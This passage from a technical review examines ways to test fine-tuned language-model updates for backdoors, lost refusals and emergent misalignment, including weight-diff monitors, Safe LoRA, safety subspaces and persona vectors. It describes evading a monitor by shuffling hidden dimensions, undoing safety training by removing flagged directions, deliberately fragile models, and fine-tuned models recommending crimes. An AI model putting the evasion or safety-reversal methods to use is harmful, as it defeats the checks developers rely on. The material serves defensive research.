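| Full fine-tuning | One word | 100% | below 0.6% |
| Full fine-tuning | Two words together | 100% | below 0.6% |
| Full fine-tuning | Either of two words | 93% | below 0.6% |
| Poisoned reinforcement learning | One phrase | 99.8% | 0.70% |

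The figures for full fine-tuning come from retrained models. An earlier set of models, whose results are still in the paper's main table, averaged 99%, 56% and 73%. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the improvement to better training data, since the earlier models often wrote incoherently. They blame the 67% on two of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary conversations and so widen the normal range. That explains only part of the shortfall, because a repeat with three rare triggers reached just 70%.

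The backdoors in the full fine-tunes were also easy to detect. Each model was trained on only 1,252 examples, half of them with the trigger, so the trigger probably dominated the update. A backdoor hidden in a few dozen of 50,000 customer-service examples might not show up in the 20 strongest channels. The monitor also flagged every use of the one-word triggers after 100 training steps, although the backdoors took about 250 steps to develop fully. It seems to detect that the model has been trained on a string, whether or not the string activates a backdoor yet.

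The unlearning experiments cover broader behaviour, testing whether the monitor could flag questions about subjects that other researchers had trained models to forget. It caught 91% of these questions for a model trained to forget Harry Potter, 95.42% for one trained to suppress harmful content, and 36% for one trained to lose hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security. False positives were below 1.8%. Zhong and Raghunathan also partly undid this training by removing the flagged directions from the activations. Combined with a prompt prefix, this raised the second model's compliance with harmful requests from 9.6% to 82.08%. In the third model it restored 77% of the lost biology score. A developer whose update is meant to add safety could use the same technique to check how easily someone with the weights could reverse the update.

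In the published algorithm, the monitor widens its range to include each flagged conversation, so the same trigger may pass the second time. It would be safer for the operator to leave the range unchanged until a person has read the conversation, but that requires a lot of reading. A service with a million conversations a day and a false positive rate of 0.6% would get 6,000 false flags daily. If ten conversations contained a real trigger, about one flag in 600 would be genuine.

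### What a reviewer can learn before release

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that the monitor scores inputs, not models, so its scores don't show a developer whether a candidate model is safe. Before release, the method gives the developer a list of directions and, for each one, the conversations that pushed the activations furthest along it. A person or another language model then has to work out what those conversations have in common.

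This can work well when the answer is known, as with the model trained to forget Harry Potter. Of roughly 5,000 extreme conversations, 94 mentioned Harry Potter, compared with at most four for each of five other models. A reviewer who read only this model's list could easily miss the subject, since it appears in fewer than 2% of the conversations. The comparison makes it obvious, even though the researchers did not use the same number of conversations for every model. A developer could make a similar comparison by running the method on a few harmless fine-tunes of the same incumbent.

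Zhong and Raghunathan also audited three popular models, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using a million conversations. GPT-5.1 summarised each direction's extreme conversations in at most ten words. The researchers found directions for jailbreak attempts in all three models, for marketing in OLMo and Llama, for Chinese ideology in Qwen, for solving equations in Llama, and for writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney in OLMo and Qwen.

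OLMo's training data are public, so the directions could be compared with the data. In a sample of 3,000 fine-tuning examples, requests for Midjourney prompts made up 0.13%, yet three directions matched them. Politics made up 3.7% and had no matching direction. The number of directions is therefore a poor guide to how much training a subject received, and a subject with no matching direction may still have been part of the fine-tuning.

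The summaries were often unhelpful. About 40% contained a word beginning with "end", usually because GPT-5.1 had described where the text broke off. None mentioned weapons or drugs. For one Llama direction, two of the ten sampled conversations were about Chinese politics and the rest were about programming, Japanese and other subjects, and the short summary left out politics. In *Weight-diff SVD for LLM Monitoring*, Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge a deeper cause, which is that the method assumes singular vectors are the right units to examine and can't handle superposition. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. Singular vectors have to be perpendicular, but there is no reason to expect that of the behaviours a model has learned.

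The monitor can flag a hidden trigger when an attacker first uses it, but finding the trigger before release is harder because the reviewer's conversations are unlikely to contain it. Two newer methods try to find backdoors without any conversation that contains the trigger. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* translates the singular vectors directly into words. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compares the suspect model with clean fine-tunes of the same base model, so it needs no poisoned examples.

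An attacker who knows about the method could evade it by shuffling the model's hidden dimensions, which would leave the model's behavior unchanged but make the result of subtracting the old weights meaningless. The check that confirms that a candidate was fine-tuned from the old model should expose this, because the cosine similarity between the two sets of weights would fall sharply. The method is untested on accidental damage. A model that has become more willing to help with crimes has no trigger to detect, and the ordinary conversations used to set the normal range already include harmful requests.

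### How LoRA and full fine-tuning differ

*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) decomposes the full weight matrices before and after training, rather than their difference. It calls a singular vector of the new matrix an intruder dimension if its cosine with every singular vector of the old matrix is below a chosen threshold. Among the ten strongest singular vectors in each matrix, it found many intruders in LoRA models and almost none in fully fine-tuned ones. Full fine-tuning mostly makes small changes to existing directions. In Llama 2 7B, intruders appeared at LoRA ranks up to 256, but a model fine-tuned on mathematics at rank 2,048 had none and resembled a fully fine-tuned model. *The Intruder Threshold* (2026) predicts how strong an update must be to create an intruder, and was accurate to within a factor of two for 82% of layers.

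Intruders contribute to forgetting. In a mathematics model trained with LoRA, shrinking the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its size reduced forgetting by a third and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. Shuttleworth and colleagues suggest that a developer choosing between two models that perform equally well should take the one with fewer intruders.

This advice is about general language ability and comes from work that did not measure refusals. It would make a poor safety test because nearly every full fine-tune would pass, including the harmful ones. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples broke the refusals of models that had previously resisted every attack in the test. Even when the researchers picked the examples that conflicted least with the safety training, more than 52% of attacks succeeded.

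LoRA usually forgets less than full fine-tuning, even at equal task accuracy, though Shuttleworth and colleagues found exceptions at high learning rates and when they trained on several tasks in sequence. But LoRA preserved safety less well than full fine-tuning in the best-controlled comparison, Drake and Eberstadt's *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 examples of insecure code and tested for emergent misalignment with questions unrelated to code. The LoRA models gave misaligned answers 3.41% of the time. The fully fine-tuned models did so 0.34% of the time, not clearly more often than models trained on secure code.

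Full fine-tuning still gave only 6 misaligned answers in 800, compared with 2 for the secure-code control, when Drake and Eberstadt lowered its learning rate until its training loss matched LoRA's. The low number was therefore not simply a result of learning less. They suggest that a low-rank update has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so it strengthens a general tendency to misbehave that the model already has. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64, which supports this explanation, although the higher-rank adapters also fitted the training data better.

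Full fine-tuning still isn't safe, because the same model gave misaligned answers about 22% of the time after full fine-tuning on bad medical advice. The advantage over LoRA also depended on the model, because 7B and 14B versions trained on insecure code with LoRA showed little misalignment at any rank. *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026) likewise reports a larger loss of refusals with LoRA than with full fine-tuning on Llama-3.1-8B, but not at matched task performance.

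The comparison reverses when the update is meant to add safety. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) found that teaching a model to refuse with LoRA preserved reasoning ability that full fine-tuning damaged, but this advantage disappeared on a small model without reasoning training.

Drake and Eberstadt's weight measurements suggest that harm may also be harder to detect in a dense update. They measured how much of each update lay along a direction that separates misaligned from aligned answers. For insecure code, the LoRA update had 3.7 times as much along this direction as a random update would. The full update had 1.4 times as much, about the same as its secure-code control. But the full fine-tunes barely misbehaved, so their updates may simply have contained little harm to detect. The LoRA signal also disappeared when the researchers used a direction built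 without any misaligned fine-tune, the only kind a tester would have before seeing a harmful update.

### Which adapter tests carry over

A tester can calculate most of the adapter features for a dense update too, but a detector trained on adapters may not work on it. The detector has learned what is normal for updates with eight or sixteen channels, so a full fine-tune would look abnormal whether or not it was harmful.

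Some tests don't use the decomposition. *SilentCall* (2026) compares the distribution of weights in each matrix before and after training, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. This statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. In two Qwen3 models with a hidden backdoor, every matrix tested had shifted further than in a harmless fine-tune. The calculation is the same for any kind of update, but all the fine-tunes used LoRA. The proposed threshold of 1.3 times the harmless shift also comes from the same few models.

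Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, compare a candidate's update with reference updates from harmful and harmless training. They measure similarity by multiplying matching entries of two updates and summing the products, which works at any rank. On LoRA updates to four models, their score separated harmful from harmless training with an AUC of 0.91 to 1.00, depending on the setting. Spectral features based on Paul's reached only 0.63 to 0.68, compared with a perfect score on Paul's own adapters. A score based on *Watch the Weights* reached 0.57 to 0.66, but Bao and colleagues applied it to the query and value matrices, whereas Zhong and Raghunathan designed it to flag inputs, using other matrices.

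| Test | Applies to a dense update? | Results on full fine-tunes |
|---|---|---|
| Size and shape of the singular values | Yes, with a noise baseline | Not tried as a test for harm |
| Strongest output directions | Yes | Zhong and Raghunathan flagged 93% to 100% of triggered conversations |
| Backdoor detectors trained on adapters | Only after retraining | Not tried |
| Number of intruder dimensions | Yes | Almost always zero, so no use for safety |
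| Distribution of individual weights | Yes | Not tried in *SilentCall* |
| Similarity to reference updates | Yes | Bao and colleagues report that it still works |

Comparing a candidate with references is the most promising of these methods for a release decision, because it scores the model itself and needs no conversations. It takes more resources for full fine-tunes than for adapters. Bao and colleagues found that four to eight reference models for each kind of training were nearly as good as sixteen. They used three kinds, so a tester would need 12 to 24 references for each incumbent. A full fine-tune of a 7-billion-weight model takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. At least four of the references must be deliberately harmful models, which the developer has to keep secure.

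## Whether harmful updates point in a recognisable direction

Training a dozen or more reference models for every incumbent is a lot of work for one test. The makers of open-weight models have often already published a base model with no safety training and the chat model they made from it, and these two can serve as references. If safety training moves the weights in a characteristic direction, a tester could compare each new update with that direction without training anything.

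### Comparing an update with the safety training

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, based a repair method on this idea. For each weight matrix they subtract the unaligned model's weights from the aligned model's and build a second matrix, C, from the difference:

V = W(aligned) − W(unaligned)

C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖,

where ‖V‖ is the Frobenius norm. Multiplying an update by C strengthens the output directions that the safety training changed most, relative to the others. The method then compares the update before and after this multiplication:

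similarity = ⟨ΔW, CΔW⟩ / (‖ΔW‖ · ‖CΔW‖),

where ⟨ , ⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds up the products. If the similarity is below a threshold τ, Safe LoRA replaces ΔW with CΔW. To use the method as a test, a tester stops before the replacement, leaves the model as it is and reports the similarity of each matrix, or the number of matrices below τ.

If V has the rows (0.3, 0.4) and (0, 0), then ‖V‖ is 0.5, and multiplying an update by C halves the update's first row and sets the second to zero. The table uses τ = 0.35, a value from one of the experiments.

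| Rows of the update | Similarity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) and (0, 4) | 0.60 | Pass |
| (1, 0) and (0, 4) | 0.24 | Flag |
| (−0.3, −0.4) and (0, 0) | 1.00 | Pass |

The last update is −V. Adding it to the aligned model gives back exactly the unaligned model, yet this update gets the best possible score, because reversing the sign of ΔW also reverses CΔW and leaves their similarity unchanged. The score shows whether an update uses the same directions as the safety training, but not whether it strengthens that training or undoes it. A tester could also compute the cosine between ΔW and V, which is −1 for this update.

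The threshold has no natural meaning either. A random update would have a similarity of about 0.71 if V were a large square matrix of random noise, but a lower one if V had a few dominant channels. A low score can therefore reflect the structure of V as much as the update.

The method worked well as a repair on the models of its time. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised its harmfulness score, rated by GPT-4 from 1 to 5, from 1.06 to 4.66. Applying the repair to every adapted matrix brought the score back to 1.06. In a more realistic case, Hsu and colleagues mixed 100 harmful examples with 1,000 dialogue summaries. The threshold selected 7 of the 64 adapted matrices, and replacing those cut the score from 2.63 to 1.30 while barely affecting the quality of the summaries. Llama-3-8B-Instruct needed about 35% of its matrices replaced. These results are for repaired models,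 so they don't give the false-pass or false-alarm rate of the similarity score as a test.

They are also weaker evidence about direction than they seem, because C is not a true projection. It rescales whatever already lies in the chosen directions instead of leaving it unchanged, and doubling V doubles C. C multiplies the size of an update by at most V's largest singular value, which is probably small because chat training changes the weights only slightly. The replaced updates may therefore be close to zero. After the repair on purely harmful data, the model's harmfulness score, refusals and general quality all nearly matched those of the original model, as one would expect if the repair had simply deleted the update.

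Hsu and colleagues also give an exact projection, V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ. If V is square, the inverse in this formula exists only when V is invertible, which makes the product the identity matrix. It would leave every update unchanged, with a similarity of 1. The adapted matrices in Llama-2-7B are square, yet they report that this version cut the score for the purely harmful data to 1.18. The matrix they computed therefore can't have been the exact projection, and rounding errors in the inverse are a likely reason. They recommend C in any case, because it takes 0.009 seconds to compute instead of 2.2.

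### Using a distance instead of an angle

Ao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Pruning LoRA*, argue that cosine similarity distinguishes poorly between objects with very many dimensions. Their method, SPLoRA, measures the distance d = ‖ΔW − PΔW‖ in each adapted layer, where P is the exact projection, and converts it into a score:

E-DIEM = (s_max − s_min) / IQR × (d − average d).

The average covers all the adapter's layers. s_max and s_min are the largest and smallest distances considered, and IQR is the gap between the 25th and 75th percentile distances. SPLoRA then deletes the update in the layers with the highest scores.

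After Llama-2-7B-Chat was trained on dialogue summaries mixed with harmful examples, it answered 25.3% of harmful prompts without a refusal phrase. Safe LoRA reduced this share to 8.6%, and SPLoRA reduced it to 6.9%. Gemma-7B was harder to repair. SPLoRA reduced its share from 70.5% to 25.6%, still above the 9.3% measured before fine-tuning. At least one published number must be a mistake, because it is a harmfulness score of 0.79 on a scale that starts at 1.

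Subtracting the average makes the score unsuitable as a release test. If one adapter has layer distances of 1, 2, 3 and 6 and another has 11, 12, 13 and 16, their E-DIEM scores are identical, although the second is much further from the safety directions in every layer. The main experiments delete the ten highest-scoring layers, a rule that would also flag ten layers in a harmless adapter. It would be better to compare the raw distances with those of adapters that have already passed other tests. That comparison would still have the earlier problem with P, which is that the true distance is zero when V is square and invertible.

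The two scores also place the damage in different layers. Ao and colleagues found that the ten layers with the highest E-DIEM scores were spread over the whole network, while the ten with the lowest cosine similarity were mostly among the first and last layers. Yet acting on either score restored most of the refusals. One explanation is that removing a large enough part of a harmful update helps wherever that part is. To check this, researchers need to compare the chosen directions with random ones.

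### Whether safety has its own directions

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct*, made this comparison in a study of five Llama and Qwen models with one to seven billion weights. They decomposed the difference between the aligned and base models into channels and kept the k strongest output directions, which together span what they call the alignment subspace. If U holds these directions as columns, P = UUᵀ is a true projection. It is not the identity, because it leaves out the weaker directions. The share of an update that lies in the subspace is

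‖PΔW‖² / ‖ΔW‖².

In the first experiment, each aligned model was trained separately on 20,000 mathematics problems and on 4,000 harmful answers. For both updates, the share that lay in the proposed safety subspace grew in proportion to k, and random directions captured just as much. If safety had its own subspace, the harmful update should have had an unusual share there. A test based on this share would not distinguish the harmful update from the mathematics one.

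The alignment directions affected behaviour more than random ones. Keeping only the part of the mathematics update that lay in the alignment directions made the model better at mathematics than keeping a random part of the same size, and doing the same with the harmful update produced more harmful answers. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions amplify whatever the training teaches.

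The second experiment used a mixture of mathematics and harmful answers, with 20% harmful data. The text describes removing the alignment directions from the update, but the published table is labelled as keeping them, and its numbers fit that label. These are some of the results, with harm scored from 1 to 5:

| Model | Measure | Before training | Strongest half of the directions kept | Random half kept | Whole update |
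|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Mathematics | 47% | 55% | 53% | 60% |
| | Harm | 1.55 | 1.80 | 1.63 | 2.16 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Mathematics | 61% | 65% | 64% | 73% |
| | Harm | 1.47 | 1.69 | 1.62 | 1.99 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 74% | 75% | 76% | 81% |
| | Harm | 1.30 | 1.60 | 1.46 | 1.96 |

No choice of directions gives the full gain in mathematics without the harm, which supports the paper's conclusion that filtering reduces usefulness. But the split is less even than the paper suggests. In the 7B model, the strongest half of the directions accounted for 45% of the increase in harm and only 14% of the gain in accuracy, while the random half accounted for 24% and 29%. The strongest half also accounted for more of the harm in the other two models. The differences are small, but they are consistent with some connection between the alignment directions and harm.

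The third experiment compared the main directions of three updates: the useful one, the harmful one, and the alignment update in reverse, which turns the aligned model back into the base model. If Q₁ and Q₂ hold the main directions of two updates, k₁ and k₂ of them, the overlap is

‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂).

The overlap is 0 when the two sets are perpendicular and 1 when one contains the other. Two random sets of 400 directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions would overlap by about 0.10. All three pairs overlapped more than random sets would, and the useful and harmful updates overlapped most. If breaking a model's safety had its own directions, the harmful update should have overlapped most with the reversed alignment update instead.

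In the fourth experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues ran mathematics prompts and two collections of harmful prompts through the models, 5,000 of each, and compared the activations. The activations from the two harmful collections did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those from the mathematics prompts.

These results count against any test that measures how much of an update lies in a safety subspace. Harmless and harmful training both move the model along the directions that change its behaviour most, so a threshold strict enough to catch the harmful update would probably also block the mathematics update.

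High overlap doesn't rule out every directional test, because the overlap ignores signs. An update and its exact opposite have an overlap of 1. When overlap is high, a developer can't remove the harm by deleting the shared directions, but a signed comparison might still tell the two updates apart. The reference-based score by Bao and colleagues, which worked well on adapters, is a comparison of this kind.

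The overlaps call for caution for two further reasons. The useful and harmful updates started from the same model and came from the same researchers, whereas the company's alignment training was much longer and used other methods. Nikolich and colleagues found that the training method alone can change an update's direction, so some of the overlap between the useful and harmful updates may come from their shared training method. Also, the difference between a chat model and its base model includes everything the chat model learned about holding a conversation, so the main directions of that difference may have little to do with safety, even if other directions do.

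### Drift towards a harmful reference

Wang and colleagues provide evidence on the other side, although they don't present it as a reply. They built separate references for danger and safety. The danger directions came from supervised training on unsafe answers, and the safety direction came from DPO on pairs of answers labelled for safety. During harmless fine-tuning they then tracked the signed projection

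p(t) = ⟨θ(t) − θ(0), V̂⟩,

where θ(t) is the set of weights at step t and V̂ is a reference direction of length 1.

In all six combinations of three models and two harmless datasets, the projection on the danger directions rose throughout training, while the projection on the safety direction stayed near zero or fell slightly below it. The effect grew when Wang and colleagues increased the number of Alpaca examples from 3,000 to 50,000. The final projection on one danger direction rose from about 8 to 12, and the safety score fell from 3.8 to −0.3.

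This pattern alone is weak evidence because the harmless runs and the danger references all used supervised training. A supervised run might move towards any supervised reference and stay perpendicular to a DPO reference, whatever its training data contained.

A second experiment largely avoids this problem. For each training example, the researchers computed the update that one training step on it would cause. They scored the example by the update's cosine similarity with the danger direction minus its cosine similarity with the safety direction. They then ranked the examples by score, took five groups of 1,000 from the highest to the lowest, and trained a separate model on each group. On Qwen3-8B, the harmful-response rates were 71%, 29%, 10%, 7% and 3%, in that order. All five models had the same training method, so the method can't explain these differences.

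The rates fell from group to group in 10 of 12 settings. Scores computed with LoRA also put five full fine-tunes in the right order, though with a narrower range, from 10.7% down to 2.6%. Using only the danger direction made the order inconsistent. The scores also depended on the weights at which they were computed. With a less sensitive starting point, the group ranked most dangerous produced a rate of 38% instead of 71%.

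Harmful updates therefore seem to share a direction, but the difference between a published chat model and its base model doesn't identify that direction well. A tester needs references made specifically to identify it, and a signed score.

### How curvature can bend training towards damage

Measuring an update too early in training can mislead a tester, even one who knows which directions matter for safety. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that a training run can start at right angles to all of these directions and later turn towards them.

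They measure sensitivity with the Fisher information matrix F, which describes how strongly the model's probabilities for safe answers react to changes in the weights. For a small change Δθ, the loss of safety is approximately

½ Δθᵀ F Δθ.

The eigenvectors of F with large eigenvalues are the sensitive directions. Let P be the projection onto the d most sensitive ones, g the gradient of the fine-tuning loss, and ∇g the matrix of that loss's second derivatives. The paper's Alignment Instability Condition has three parts:

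1. A few directions account for nearly all the sensitivity. The d largest eigenvalues of F are each at least λ, and the others add up to no more than a small number ε.
2. The first training step nearly avoids those directions, so ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε.
3. The curvature of the fine-tuning loss turns the path towards them, so ‖F^½ P ∇g g‖ ≥ γ for some positive γ.

Over a short training time t, the weights change by approximately

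−t g + ½ t² ∇g g.

The second condition ensures that the first term has almost no component along the sensitive directions. Movement along them therefore comes mainly from the second term and grows with t². The loss of safety depends on the square of that movement, so it grows with t⁴. With γ as defined here, the loss is at least about γ²t⁴/8. The paper gives the law as λγ²t⁴, up to a constant.

A model with two weights shows how fine-tuning can damage safety even when its first step does not. The weight x affects the task, the weight y affects safety, and the fine-tuning loss is −x(1 + y). Both weights start at zero. The first step changes only x, because the slope of the loss in the y direction is −x, which is zero at the start. Once x is positive, training also pushes y up. After a short time t, x is about t and y is about t²/2. If the loss of safety is 50y², it is about 0.00125 at t =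 0.1 and 0.02 at t = 0.2, so doubling the training time multiplies the damage by about 16.

Springer and colleagues call this damage inevitable, but it follows only when all three conditions hold. The law applies to the early part of training and assumes very small steps. In its simplest form, it also assumes that the model's safety behaviour is optimal before fine-tuning. Some of their own runs showed no damage. LoRA training of Llama-3.2-3B on dialogue summaries or on 100 mathematics problems moved its harm score only from 1.11 to 1.10.

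There is little direct evidence for the mechanism. To check the first condition, the researchers computed gradients on 100 safe answers, used random projection to compress each gradient to 4,096 numbers per weight matrix, and built F from the results. Its eigenvalues fell off steeply, as the theory requires. However, a matrix built from 100 gradients can have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, so the small sample guarantees part of this drop. The experiments didn't measure γ or test whether damage grows with the fourth power of training time. The runs by Wang and colleagues moved fastest towards danger at the beginning, when this theory predicts slow movement, although they used different reference directions and a changing learning rate could have affected the speed.

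### What a tester could compute

For a finished update, Springer and colleagues propose an overlap score,

(R ΔW)ᵀ F (R ΔW),

where ΔW is written as one long list of numbers and R is the random projection that compresses it. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets. These are some of the harm scores after full fine-tuning, on a scale from 1 to 5, together with what the paper reports about the overlap:

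| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | |
| 100 random mathematics problems | 3.42 | 1.38 | Low |
| 100 Alpaca examples chosen because they do damage | 3.68 | 3.70 | Not clearly above harmless data |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | Similar to openly harmful data |
| Openly harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.51 | High |

The score correctly groups bad medical advice with openly harmful data. A release test based on it would probably miss the damaging Alpaca examples, which a data filter would also miss. It might also pass the Qwen model trained on mathematics, whose harm score nearly tripled, though the judge may have been reacting to incoherent answers. For LoRA updates, the researchers found no clear relation between overlap and harm. They suggest that intruder dimensions make the incumbent's F a less reliable guide, or that adapters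 need the second-order term.

The score can be computed quickly without the compression. F is an average of products of gradients, so the uncompressed score is the average of (gᵢ · ΔW)² over the safe answers, where gᵢ is the gradient for answer i. A tester who has the update needs one backward pass through the incumbent and one dot product for each safe answer. For 100 answers and a model with seven billion weights, this should take minutes on one large GPU. Skipping the compression would also remove the random noise that Springer and colleagues suspect is hiding the Alpaca examples.

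They describe computing the second-order term as prohibitively expensive. That is true of the whole matrix ∇g, but γ depends only on the product ∇g g, which a tester can estimate from two gradients taken close together:

∇g g ≈ [g(θ + hg) − g(θ)] / h,

where h is a small number. This should cost about two passes through the fine-tuning data, though rounding errors could make the estimate noisy, and a useful γ would still need a threshold checked against real models. The estimate would be most useful before training. After training, the update already includes any bending, so a release test can measure the final ΔW and ignore the path.

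### What tests of the incumbent leave open

*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that no test of the current model's outputs can establish that the model is robust to later updates. A developer therefore cannot use such a test to justify testing those updates only lightly.

Two models can give the same answers and still respond differently to training. For example, a model that multiplies its input by a and then by b returns the input unchanged if a = b = 1 or if a = 10 and b = 0.1, so no one can tell these two versions apart by their answers. If each is then trained for one step to answer 2 when the input is 1, using squared error and a step size of 0.1, the first version answers 1.21 and the second answers 11.01.

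The theorem concerns a list of forbidden answers and a dataset for the next update. A model is aligned if it gives none of the forbidden answers, and robust if it still gives none after one step of gradient descent on that dataset, whatever the step size. The formal proof makes these assumptions:

- A robust, aligned network exists, and a simpler network can approximate it closely.
- The last part of that simpler network consists of two linear layers with at least two hidden units between them, and only these layers change in the update.
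- The update is a single gradient step on squared error, though the researchers say that the argument extends to other losses.
- The model makes some error on the update data, and the forbidden question is neither unrelated to those data nor equivalent to them in the hidden layer, in a precise geometric sense.

Under these assumptions, some other setting of the weights gives the same output for every input before the update, but a chosen forbidden answer after it. A tester who sees only outputs can't tell the two models apart before the update, even with unlimited questions. The update data can be entirely harmless. A second theorem shows that the number of forbidden answers concealed this way may grow in proportion to the model's number of hidden units.

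This shows that such models exist, but not that they are common. Bakman and colleagues also deliberately produced fragile versions of two language models to test whether the effect can occur in practice. The table gives the percentage of safe answers on AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests, before and after one training step on 32 harmless examples.

| Model | Before | After a step on Alpaca | After a step on Dolly | After a step on mathematics |
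|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, original | 97.5 | 97.3 | 98.7 | 97.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, fragile | 95.4 | 8.5 | 22.3 | 92.3 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 85.2 | 80.9 | 78.8 | 78.6 |
| Mistral-7B, fragile | 94.8 | 4.4 | 8.0 | 85.3 |

Before the update, the fragile Mistral model scored better than the original, so a developer choosing between them on this test would have picked the fragile one. The researchers found similar collapses in honesty and the protection of private information. In a separate experiment with random text, the amount of hidden behaviour a model could store grew roughly in proportion to the rank of its LoRA adapter.

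The fragile models' outputs were not identical to the originals', so a broader test might have found a difference. Bakman and colleagues reply that someone building such a model could train it to behave well on any published benchmark. They don't claim that ordinary training produces models this fragile, and the original models hardly changed after one step. The risk is greatest for a company that downloads a model from an unknown source and fine-tunes it.

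The theorem does not weaken tests of the candidate itself. Once the update is finished, the developer can measure the candidate's behaviour directly by giving it harmful prompts, within the usual limits of sample size and coverage. The incumbent's results still provide a baseline for a paired comparison, but they can't replace the candidate's. The developer should also test the exact weights that users will get, after any adapter merging and compression. Bakman and colleagues cite attacks in which storing the weights less precisely was enough to trigger the misbehaviour.

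Before building on a downloaded model, a company can briefly fine-tune a copy on a sample of its own data and test the result. The sample should resemble the data for the planned update, because a trial on mathematics problems would have missed most of the damage that a single training step on Alpaca caused. A successful trial applies only to that kind of update, so the company has to test the new weights again if it later trains on something else.

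## Measuring what the update changes inside the model

A candidate can refuse every request on a list of harmful prompts and still misbehave on harmless requests. The best-studied case is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws, and the model began praising dictators and recommending crimes in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Several groups have since looked for signs of this change in the model's activations. A tester who can read the activations of both the incumbent and the candidate can look for these signs before the candidate gives a bad answer.

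### Why a refusal test can miss it

A refusal benchmark measures how often a model complies with harmful requests, so it contains none of the harmless questions that reveal emergent misalignment. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a GPT-4o model fine-tuned to give wrong advice about car maintenance. When a user who needed money quickly asked for ten ideas, the original model suggested freelance work and selling valuables, while the fine-tuned model suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

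A model can also fail to refuse harmful requests without being broadly misaligned. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse. It would do badly on any refusal benchmark, but it scored only 7% for misalignment on 44 open questions, and the bad answers came from a few narrow areas. It became broadly misaligned only after fine-tuning on bad advice.

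Open questions can still understate the problem, because the rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on which questions the tester picks. Betley and colleagues found that 20% of sampled answers were misaligned on eight questions they had selected, but 6% were on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. Nadaf (2026) reports both rates in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* and describes the usual scoring. A judge rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, a minimum that excludes nonsense.

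Betley and colleagues also ran a control that presented the same kind of flawed code as material for a security course, and most of the misalignment disappeared. A data filter that only detects insecure code would therefore not distinguish a harmful dataset from a nearly harmless one.

The original model's activations can help a tester choose questions. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) ran the original models on 822 prompts from real users and measured how far each prompt's activations were from the average for the fine-tuning data. Prompts farther from that average tended to get less harmful answers from the fine-tuned model, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also predicted alignment scores on individual questions from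 the model's activations before fine-tuning. A company that trains a model on medical advice should therefore include open requests for advice in its test, because questions of a very different kind may reveal little.

### Turning a trait into a direction

At each layer, a language model represents a token as a list of several thousand numbers, h. To find the direction that goes with a trait, a tester records h while the model processes two contrasting sets of answers, such as reckless and cautious ones, then averages each set and subtracts:

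d = (h̄(reckless) − h̄(cautious)) / ‖h̄(reckless) − h̄(cautious)‖.

The division gives d a length of 1. The tester then runs both models on the same neutral prompts and computes

shift = (h̄(candidate) − h̄(incumbent)) · d.

Suppose a layer has only two numbers, and the averages are (3, 5) for reckless answers and (0, 1) for cautious ones. The difference is (3, 4), so d is (0.6, 0.8). If the incumbent's average on neutral prompts is (2, 1) and the candidate's is (3, 3), the shift is 1 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.2. Another candidate at (6, −2) is more than twice as far from the incumbent, but its shift is 4 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.8 = 0 because the measurement detects only the trait that the tester chose.

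The direction also depends on how the tester builds the contrast. Reckless and cautious answers differ in wording and subject as well as attitude, and the subtraction captures all three differences. Nadaf avoids this by giving the model the same answer twice, once after a system prompt describing a reckless speaker and once after one describing a cautious speaker, so only the description can explain the difference.

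Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025, using the same kind of subtraction. They gave the model an evil or a kind system prompt, and used the resulting vectors to monitor and predict how fine-tuning would change its character. Computing these vectors doesn't require a misaligned model, so a tester can prepare them from the current model before the first update arrives.

### How well the shift predicts misbehaviour

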